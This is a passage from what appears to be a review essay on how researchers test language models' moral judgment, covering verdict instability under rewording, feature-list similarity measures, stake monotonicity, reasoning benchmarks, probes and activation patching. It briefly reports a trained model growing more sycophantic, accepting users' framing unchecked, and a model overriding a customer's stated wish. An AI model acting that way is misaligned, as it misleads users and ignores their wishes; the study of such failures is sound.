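DeepSeek's changes may still be noise, but GPT-4.1's almost certainly aren't, since its figure is well above even the published noise floor. So trivial edits seem to change some verdicts, probably around one in twenty for GPT-4.1.

But some of those edits may not have been trivial. In one of the paper's examples, the edit removed a sentence in which a woman gave her height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. The post was about body image, so her weight could well affect how a reader understands a remark about it. It is therefore not obvious that a person or model would be right to give the same verdict after the edit.

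Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect. Verdicts changed 21.3% of the time when the post became an ordinary first-person account without the forum's slang, and 27.3% of the time when it became a story about "the main person". The facts stayed the same, but people describing their own quarrels have a motive to slant their accounts, and a reader may reasonably trust a neutral narrator more. The researchers accept that these rewrites can subtly change who seems responsible or what someone seems to have intended. Some of the changed verdicts, which averaged 24.3%, are therefore defensible responses to a change in the evidence. This probably doesn't explain all of them, because the models had no information about the third-person narrator, who could have been the original writer.

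The remaining six edits each added a sentence meant to influence the verdict, and they changed 10.8% of verdicts. At least some of these sentences are morally relevant. In one, the narrator admits, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". A judge can reasonably treat that as evidence, just as we would blame a nurse who forgets Bielski's dose more if she also forgot it last week. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, but it still counts because those people may know more about the dispute than the post reveals. The paper puts these sentences in a separate class for this reason.

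A reaction to "I don't think I did anything wrong here" is harder to defend. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When that statement replaced his closing question about whether he had been unfair, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Sentences like this generally made the narrator look slightly worse. A refusal to consider fault is little evidence of whether he was wrong to question her about the tea, although it may reveal something about a person's character, and people do distrust those who protest their innocence.

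Verdicts changed least often when the model had originally blamed the other party, and most often when it had blamed everyone or no one. Of the changes, 58% reversed whether the narrator was at fault.

### How the tester asks

The same study also changed the request while leaving the post unchanged. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put them, changed 22.5%, and for GPT-4.1 it changed 39%. The instructions had the same wording in both places, so nothing about the dispute could justify the different verdicts.

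When the models were given only the post, with no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, and answers blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice instead of a ruling, so another model had to infer a verdict from each reply. Two human readers doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% must reflect disagreement about what a reply meant.

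Shaw and colleagues conclude that the form of the request matters more than anything in the post. This is probably true, but the margin is smaller than it looks, because the test of the request used a larger share of unstable cases than the test of the edits. The request was tested on 100 unaltered posts, 25 for each way of assigning fault according to GPT-4.1's earlier verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. Even so, developers who worry about irrelevant details in a prompt, such as the weather, should worry at least as much about where the instructions go. Changing the labels on the answers can also matter, and Shaw and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Oh and Demberg among the audits that found effects from such small changes.

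Reasoning at length before answering did not generally protect models from changing their verdicts. Four models that reason this way, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on a set of 1,200 original and altered posts. They often rechecked their conclusions, but mostly on cases where verdicts were already unstable. Among the three models whose reasoning was visible, verdicts agreed across different forms of the request 38% of the time if the model had checked itself every time, and 76% of the time if it never had. Difficult cases probably led to both the checking and the instability, rather than the checking making verdicts unstable.

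### Comparing lists of relevant features

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* comes from largely the same group as the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Its test set, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The researchers gave each case to eight models released between February and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 itself. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features without giving a verdict.

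They then asked again after adding one of three kinds of material:

- one of the 30 stories from Shaw and colleagues;
- an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot;
- irrelevant details within the case.

In one case, the Patel family meets each New Year to divide up the care of their elderly relatives. Anika wants to pay an agency instead because she thinks the ritual puts pressure on the same women every year. The altered version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs, a soft sigh from Anika's mother, and the fact that Anika works as a nurse. Two experts reviewed a sample of 30 altered cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But Anika's job could easily matter in a dispute about who should provide care, and the sigh may be a sign of what her mother wants.

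To compare two lists, the researchers turned each feature into a long row of numbers using a separate language model, so that features with similar meanings got similar rows. They then found the closest match in the other list for every feature and averaged the results. In symbols, the similarity of list $A$ to list $B$ is

$$s(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\cos(a,b)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of features in $A$, and $\cos(a,b)$ is 1 when two rows point in exactly the same direction and lower when they differ.

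Average similarity between the lists for the clean and altered cases ranged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for several other models. Lists for unrelated cases had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Every model scored well above its own baseline for unrelated cases with every kind of added material. The researchers conclude that the models still identified substantially the same moral content.

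This floor is very low, however, because a list that scores at the floor has no more in common with the original list than a list about a different case does. A model could make serious mistakes and still score above it. Suppose a model lists ten features after reading the story about the drunk man. Nine match the original list with a similarity of 0.86, and the tenth, the smell of urine, matches at 0.60, about the level for unrelated cases. The average is still 0.83. Even if half the features came from the distracting story, the average would be 0.73, well above nearly every floor in the study.

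A more useful comparison would be between two lists that the same model produced for the same clean case, which would show how much the lists vary when nothing has been added. The paper doesn't report this. Each model answered every version of a case three times, but the researchers pooled the three lists before comparing versions. If separate clean lists typically matched at 0.86, the added material would have had little or no effect, whereas if they matched at 0.97, the effect would have been considerable. Comparing the three clean answers to each case would allow at least a rough version of this check.

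Claude Opus 4.6's scores are some indirect evidence for the optimistic reading. They were between 0.845 and 0.858 in every comparison, whether the added material was a picnic, a drunk, a ticking clock or an old conversation. If the added material had much effect, the scores would probably have varied more. It is more likely that this model's lists would score about 0.85 even with nothing added, because it words the same feature differently each time.

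The number of features did differ significantly from the clean version in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and added material. The researchers think that the models were mostly dividing the same content into more or fewer items. That may be right, but they don't report whether the lists got longer or shorter, and they acknowledge that the similarity measure may be too coarse to detect real moral changes. As a check, they tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored at or below the average floor in several conditions. This shows that the measure can detect a collapse, but one wouldn't expect a leading model to collapse.

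They also admit that a model could pass by giving the same generic list, such as "harm, fairness and consent", for every version of a case. The test includes no morally relevant changes to guard against this. The floors suggest that these models did not give one list for everything, since their lists for unrelated cases were clearly less alike. But a model could still use one standard list for medical cases and another for family disputes.

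### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. Distracting stories had the largest effects on models with three or four billion parameters, while GPT-4.1 was much steadier on the same clear-cut choices. Kilov and colleagues published their paper in July 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The eight models in MORPH-1K are newer, and the researchers set all of them to reason at length. Any of these differences could have made some models more stable than others, and no study changes just one of them across leading models.

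The difficulty of the case seems to matter as much. When the choice was clear-cut, GPT-4.1 gave the right action a probability of nearly 99% even after an unpleasant story, but surface edits changed about 7% of its verdicts on Reddit disputes. This may also explain why reasoning helped Qwen with 50 clear-cut choices but gave the larger reasoning models no obvious protection on Reddit disputes. Thinking for longer should make a model more likely to find a clear answer if there is one, but it can lead to either verdict when both sides have good arguments.

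Results for the same model on the same kind of case can also look different depending on the measure. Shaw and colleagues found no significant change in GPT-4.1's average verdicts on Reddit disputes, whereas *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that surface edits changed individual verdicts. Both can be true, because the edits moved verdicts in both directions about equally often, and such changes cancel out in an average, as they did when Luna answered the same prompts twice. An average can show whether distractors make a model harsher, but it can hide changes to individual verdicts, as it would if a ticking clock led a model to deny Mr Bielski the dose and to give it to someone else the next day.

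Stories were also easier to ignore in MORPH-1K because they came before the instructions. The model read the irrelevant story first and then a request for the relevant features "in the following story", which made it obvious that the first story was not part of the case. A model that ignored the first story may simply have been following instructions about which text to read. Shaw and colleagues used the same 30 stories but joined them to the case with "Later", as if everything had happened to one person.

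A model can list the same features every time and still change its verdict. It could always mention Harding's need and the promise to Bielski, for example, but give the promise more weight after reading about a drunk. Shaw and colleagues found some evidence of this. They classified the moral values, such as fairness and loyalty, in the explanations that models gave for their Reddit verdicts. The values hardly changed when a story came first, even for Qwen, whose verdicts changed a lot. The good results for the newest models are therefore compatible with the bad results for the older ones, and they don't show whether an irrelevant story would change a 2026 model's decision about who gets the drug.

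## What relevant changes, stated reasons and internal representations show

A model that keeps its verdict when a tester adds a ticking clock to the case may be ignoring just the clock or the whole case. To find out which, the tester has to change something morally relevant. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Arno Libert, Derck Prinzhorn and Daan Henselmans made both morally relevant and morally irrelevant changes and measured how nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reacted.

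### Raising the stakes

Each model acted as an agent that could take one action or hold back. The researchers designed three situations in which either choice was defensible:

- A chemical plant has a leak. An engineer asks the agent to enter an intervention code, but the agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
- A confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and the agent can recommend it again.
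- A prospective customer of a financial service asks what it does with her data. The agent can answer, or it can just link to the privacy policy, which its instructions prefer.

Each situation had five versions with increasing stakes. In the worst leak, the chemicals poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and the most expensive upgrade costs half the customer's monthly pension. The researchers also worded every version in five ways and ran each combination 100 times.

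Monotonicity is the requirement that, as the stakes rise and nothing else changes, the model's willingness to act moves in only one direction or stays where it is. The score compares the overall change with the total movement along the way:

$$M=\frac{|p_5-p_1|}{|p_2-p_1|+|p_3-p_2|+|p_4-p_3|+|p_5-p_4|}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of runs in which the model acts at level $j$. The researchers also reduce the denominator by the back-and-forth that chance alone would produce.

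Suppose a tester makes Harding's likely loss worse in five steps, and a model gives her the dose in 10%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 95% of runs. The overall change and the total movement are both 85 points, so $M$ is 1. If the second and third figures were swapped, the total movement would be 145 points and $M$ would be about 0.59. A model with the swapped figures has something wrong with it, because it became less willing to help Harding when her need grew between the second and third steps.

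Most models did well on this test, and 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation scored at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and in 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often when the upgrade cost half the pension, an increase that is hard to defend.

But a high score is weak evidence of understanding. A model that always gives the dose to Bielski, however much Harding needs it, scores 1 because its willingness to help Harding never reverses direction. A model that becomes steadily less willing to help Harding as her need grows also scores 1, because the measure accepts movement in either direction. The researchers designed it this way to avoid assuming which action is right. The test can therefore detect incoherent responses to the stakes, but not whether a model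 responds to them for the right reason, or at all.

### Wording, indecision and resolved dilemmas

The researchers also used these runs to score verdict stability and decisiveness. Verdict stability requires the same behaviour under every wording. Decisiveness is highest when a model nearly always acts or nearly always holds back, and falls to zero when it does each half the time. The researchers tested a fourth property, Pareto viability, in separate runs with added information that resolves the dilemma, so that everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge permit it. A model that always takes the better option scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

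For each situation, the table gives the geometric mean of the four scores, which is zero if any score is zero. The last column shows the largest difference that wording made to how often a model acted when the stakes were the same.

| Model | Chemical leak | Privacy question | Upgrade | Largest effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
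| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

The researchers stress that three situations are too few to rank the models. Still, the effects of wording are striking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never acted under one wording and almost always did under another, a difference of 99 points. A full rewrite changes much more than a sentence about the weather does, and it may shift the emphasis a little, but that is unlikely to justify a complete reversal.

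A model that goes from almost never choosing an option to almost always choosing it when the question is reworded is basing its choice on the wording, even if both options are defensible and it has no strong reason to prefer either. Decisiveness seems a questionable requirement in such cases. If Harding and Bielski need the dose equally and nobody has promised it to either, the nurse should toss a coin, and she would score zero for decisiveness. But she would still favour each patient half the time, however a colleague worded the question.

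The resolved dilemmas come closest to a test of understanding because they resemble the wristband case, in which a reason holds at first and then stops applying. In the privacy situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered the customer directly, presumably because people are entitled to know what happens to their data. In one resolved version, the legal team warns that the internal documents contain errors, and the customer would rather read the policy online. Answering directly no longer serves her, yet the model sometimes still did so. Its Pareto score of 0.43 means that it took the better option in about 71% of the resolved trials. If it answered directly in every trial where it should have, it held back in only about 43% of the trials where answering was the wrong choice.

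GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. It was unstable and indecisive while the privacy question was open, but it took the better option every time once extra information settled the question. A model can thus respond perfectly to a decisive reason and still be swayed by wording when the reasons are balanced. GPT-5.4's success on the resolved versions is some evidence that it is sensitive to reasons, but those versions state outright what everybody wants and allows, so a model could succeed by following the latest instruction.

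Training a model to be more consistent may not make it more sensitive to what matters. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. After training, it gave definite verdicts more often, and on one set of moral choices it changed them only about half as often when the presentation changed. But it also became more likely to accept the user's framing, and it was no less sycophantic. The paper suggests that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. If a nurse asks, "Since Bielski has the better claim, how do I break it to Harding?", such a model may consistently help her tell Harding without checking whether Bielski has the better claim.

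The steadiness didn't carry over to other tasks either. When the same model judged pairs of arguments, it reversed its verdict in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before.

### Marking the reasons

If a model says that Harding should get the dose because she may lose a kidney, that looks like better evidence than the verdict alone. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests such reasons using 1,000 moral situations and 23,018 criteria for reasoning about them, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight from −3 to +3. In the nurse's case, noting that she owes Bielski an explanation might earn two points. A language model then checks another model's "thinking trace", the reasoning it writes before its answer, against each criterion.

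Fourteen models from 2025 satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 52.7% of those about identifying the relevant considerations. They did worst, at 47.9%, on explaining how the considerations bear on one another. The criteria don't seem to favour one side of a dilemma. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference.

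However, the benchmark has a large gap on irrelevant features, because more than nine in ten of its criteria reward a model for including something. A trace that covers need and the promise, and then counts Tuesday in Harding's favour, loses no points unless an expert thought to write a criterion against it. A model can therefore score well by mentioning everything. Length does seem to affect scores. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one, and the paper suggests that this is because smaller models have to spell out steps that larger ones take silently. Correcting for length partly reversed this pattern. The comparison between companies is also uncertain, because the traces of closed models tend to be only summaries of their reasoning.

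The marks don't show whether the reasons influenced the answer. The quality of a model's trace and of its final response correlated at 0.47 with the correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither figure is statistically significant with so few models. Even a strong correlation could arise because some models write better in both places. The tone of an explanation is even weaker evidence, because it shows only how sure a model sounds. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures tone by subtracting the number of expressions of uncertainty per 100 words from the number of expressions of confidence.

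### Recovering an argument

Hills's list includes the abilities to draw a conclusion from the reasons for it and to supply the reasons for a conclusion. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested something close to both. They extracted arguments from three encyclopedia articles on the main moral theories. In some questions they gave the model the premises and asked for the conclusion, and in others they did the reverse.

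The score, called F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the model's claims that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct claims that the model found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that gives four conclusions, one of them correct, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores only 0.4. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which seems poor.

Kierans and colleagues then showed that much of this came from how they had asked the questions. The models were listing too many conclusions, or splitting one compound claim into two correct halves that the marking system rejected. When the researchers told each model how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and other models improved by similar amounts. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most models. Each of the five models in this follow-up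 scored between 0.65 and 0.68 in its best format, but these scores are optimistic because the researchers picked the formats after seeing the results. Using one fixed format for all five raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

So neither the low scores nor the higher ones show whether models can follow moral arguments. When Kierans and colleagues removed the source text from the questions about conclusions, most models did about as well or better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27. The researchers infer that the models already knew these famous arguments. Such a model resembles Jones, who plays chess well by copying a grandmaster's moves. The researchers call the task a proxy, since recovering a published argument doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case. They also have no human scores for comparison, and their automatic marker's scores agreed only moderately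 with a person's.

*MOREBENCH* comes a little closer to testing whether models can apply a theory, with 150 situations in which the model must reason within a named one. Models did best on Kant's ethics (65.9%) and utilitarianism (64.8%), and worse on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and on a theory that bases morality on bargaining between self-interested people (56.7%). The differences would probably be smaller if models were working out each theory's consequences from its definition, unless some theories are harder to apply. The paper suggests that the first two may be more common in academic writing. If so, familiarity may again explain the higher scores.

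### Condemning an act and helping with it

A model's judgments of actions can also reveal what it treats as a reason. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 stories like the one about Julie and Mark, in which people break a taboo without hurting anyone. The models condemned these acts in much the same pattern as people do, though a little more leniently. Their ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how much it would bother them, not on their ratings of how harmful it was.

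It is hard to know what a language model's rating of "bother" means. It may be a prediction of how people would react, in which case the model has learned that people condemn what disgusts them. Reproducing this pattern would not show whether people's disgust ought to affect their verdicts.

In the second experiment, GPT-5 had the chance to help someone carry out the acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often did what the user asked. It always refused requests that involved explicit malicious intent. The paper concludes that models don't reliably turn moral judgements into limits on what they do.

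There is also a more charitable explanation. People often help with things they disapprove of, as when a librarian lends a book she finds repellent, but refuse when somebody might get hurt. GPT-5 may have been doing the same. If disgust without harm is morally irrelevant, its conduct was better than its verdicts. Somewhat like Huckleberry Finn, it would have acted for reasons other than the ones it would have given. A single control with malicious intent isn't enough to tell whether this explanation is right or the model just tends to comply.

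### Reading a concept from a model's internal state

Researchers can sometimes look for reasons inside the model instead of asking for them. At each point in a text, a language model holds a long row of numbers, its hidden state, which it passes from layer to layer and finally uses to predict the next word. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on these rows to detect one property of the text. A linear probe calculates

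$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that training sets so that the score is high when the property is present. The row $w$ then marks a direction in the space of hidden states.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small models with published training data. Each probe had to distinguish sentences about one moral concern, such as care, fairness or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. All six reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on small test sets. They were well above chance even at the first layer, where a model has done little more than look up the words, so vocabulary alone may explain much of their accuracy.

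The average cosine between the six moral directions was about 0.26, where 0 would mean right angles, so the model distinguished the concerns but also represented something they had in common. For six non-moral properties, including tense and topic, the average was only 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson calls this combination of difference and overlap a precondition for moral reasoning, but acknowledges that the study did not control for emotional charge. The six directions may overlap only because sentences about things like cruelty and betrayal are upsetting.

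A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe detects. A hospital database may contain every patient's surname although no doctor ever looks at it. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers add it to the hidden state and see whether the output changes, which they call steering:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ controls the strength and sign of the push. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers found directions for five moral concerns by comparing the average hidden states for different kinds of scenario. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire changed roughly in proportion to the push.

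The directions also distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral concern from comparison posts, even in models trained only to predict text. Some of these distinctions were slight, since the paper's lower limit corresponds to a labelled post outscoring a comparison post about 55% of the time. Still, the steering results are good evidence that the directions affect what models write, though they don't show that a model applies a concern where it is relevant. Steering a model towards care may make it agree more strongly that suffering matters, but the nurse needs a model that doesn't treat greater need as a claim to a drug the patient's body can't absorb.

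Editing a model's internal states might also make it ignore a feature. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) is an attempt to reduce bias using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. If developers could find and delete the internal direction that carries a patient's ethnic group, the model might treat Harding and Bielski alike whatever their groups, which would be valuable for a hospital. But, like Ruth with surnames, the model would have trouble when the group did matter, for instance if a dangerous reaction to the drug were common in that group.

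### Features that follow a word

A single direction may mix several ideas. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by describing each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned collection:

$$h\approx\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i+b$$

Each $d_i$ is a "feature", and $f_i(h)$ is how active it is. At any one time, $f_i(h)$ is zero for nearly all features. In one model, Yu and colleagues found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of the 20 cases they tested, pushing along the ten features closest to a moral concern changed the questionnaire answers at least as much as pushing along the whole direction.

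Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how easily such features can be misinterpreted. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, needs an evaluation to complete it and contains the word "morally". A feature that is active on it could be responding to any of these. In a small Llama model, they found 91 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, with an average activity of 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised the activity to 0.096, and changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" lowered it to 0.007.

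So these features mostly detected the word "morally". When a prompt ended in that word, they responded almost as strongly to a harvest after steady rain as to cruelty. Liga and colleagues found this in all 14 feature collections they tested, across seven models. Features they selected by comparing moral prompts with prompts about manners or prudence depended more on content. This may be why Yu and colleagues got better results, since they too compared moral concerns with breaches of ordinary social norms. The collections also missed most of what changed inside the model between the good and bad versions of an act, so the model could have a moral feature that doesn't appear in them.

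### Copying activity between paired prompts

The main experiment by Liga and colleagues used a more direct method, activation patching, to study attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position. They gave a model "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and measured how much it favoured words like "right" over words like "wrong". Then they ran the prompt again, but replaced the output of one head with the output it had produced for "Comforting a crying child". If the model's answer became more favourable, that head carried part of the difference between the two prompts.

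They wrote such pairs about morality, and others about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227, including 40 in which nobody's conduct was in question. Comparing the size of the effects directly would have been misleading. In an earlier comparison with neutral prompts, 442 of the 512 heads in one model had significantly larger effects on moral prompts, which would make nearly the whole model look moral. The researchers therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

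$$\text{share}_{ih}=\frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}$$

where $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$.

In each of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers took the ten attention heads that had seemed most tied to morality in the earlier comparison. On the new pairs, these heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral judgements as for judgements of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Disabling the heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better version of an act, whether the standard was moral or not. The heads mattered even for phrases about something good or bad happening to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

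The heads are therefore part of a general system for telling good from bad. This makes Reblitz-Richardson's missing control look more important, because the common element in the six moral directions might be evaluation in general. But relying on a general system does not in itself count against moral understanding. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate faculty for morality, and Nadia presumably applies the same general intelligence to surnames as to train timetables.

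The models also identified which standard was at stake. When Liga and colleagues had them complete the phrase "is a matter of", their answers matched the human raters' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Information about the standard had a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the direction in the model's internal representations that carried this information weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all.

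Another set of pairs changed only who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus without fastening your own. The models judged the harm to others more severely in 11 of 28 comparisons and less severely in none. A classifier trained on the main pairs could tell from the hidden states which version was the moral one about 90% of the time. The models distinguished the versions by a relevant difference that depends on one or two words, and vocabulary about harm can't explain this because both versions describe the same harm.

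These are small models completing short phrases, not leading chatbots giving advice. When Liga and colleagues asked for a choice between two options instead of an evaluative word, the ten heads were clearly important in only about half of the models. The two versions in each pair also always differ in something relevant, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model when it ignores a weekday, or when the weekday starts to matter.

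### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

On an optimistic reading, models understand moral considerations fairly well, but their answers don't reliably show it. Yu and colleagues take a similar view, concluding that models have structured moral concepts and do not merely mimic moral language. Several other results fit this reading. Scores rose when Kierans and colleagues clarified the question, most models responded coherently to rising stakes, and GPT-5.4 made perfect choices once the privacy dilemma was resolved. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a similar possibility, in which a model has a stable underlying policy and the wording adds errors to its answers. If so, training the model to ignore irrelevant variation might make its answers follow that policy more closely.

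The optimist has to explain why the errors are so large. If a nurse nearly always gave Harding the dose when one colleague described the case, and almost never when another did, she would have trouble convincing anyone that she had a settled view of patients' needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem when it insisted on answering a customer who no longer wanted an answer, because it was following a very stable policy. It had apparently learned that openness is good, but not to stop when openness served nobody.

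The same paper also considers a sceptical reading, on which models have no underlying policy and the wording itself helps determine their verdicts, because they predict each next word from the exact words so far. If this is right, the effects of paraphrase are to be expected, as are features that respond to the word "morally" and arguments that a model can complete without reading the text.

Relevant changes are harder for the sceptic to explain. If only wording mattered, the models' willingness to act, averaged over five wordings, should not have followed the stakes as smoothly as it usually did. Nor should the same ten heads have mattered for sentences that Liga and colleagues had not written. Yet on 400 scenarios from an older ethics test, disabling those heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between how the models judged acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for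 ten heads chosen at random. These are probably regularities in text too, as the sceptic can say, but a regularity that connects a worse outcome with a stronger reason, across different wordings, is part of what the nurse needs to know about Harding's kidney.
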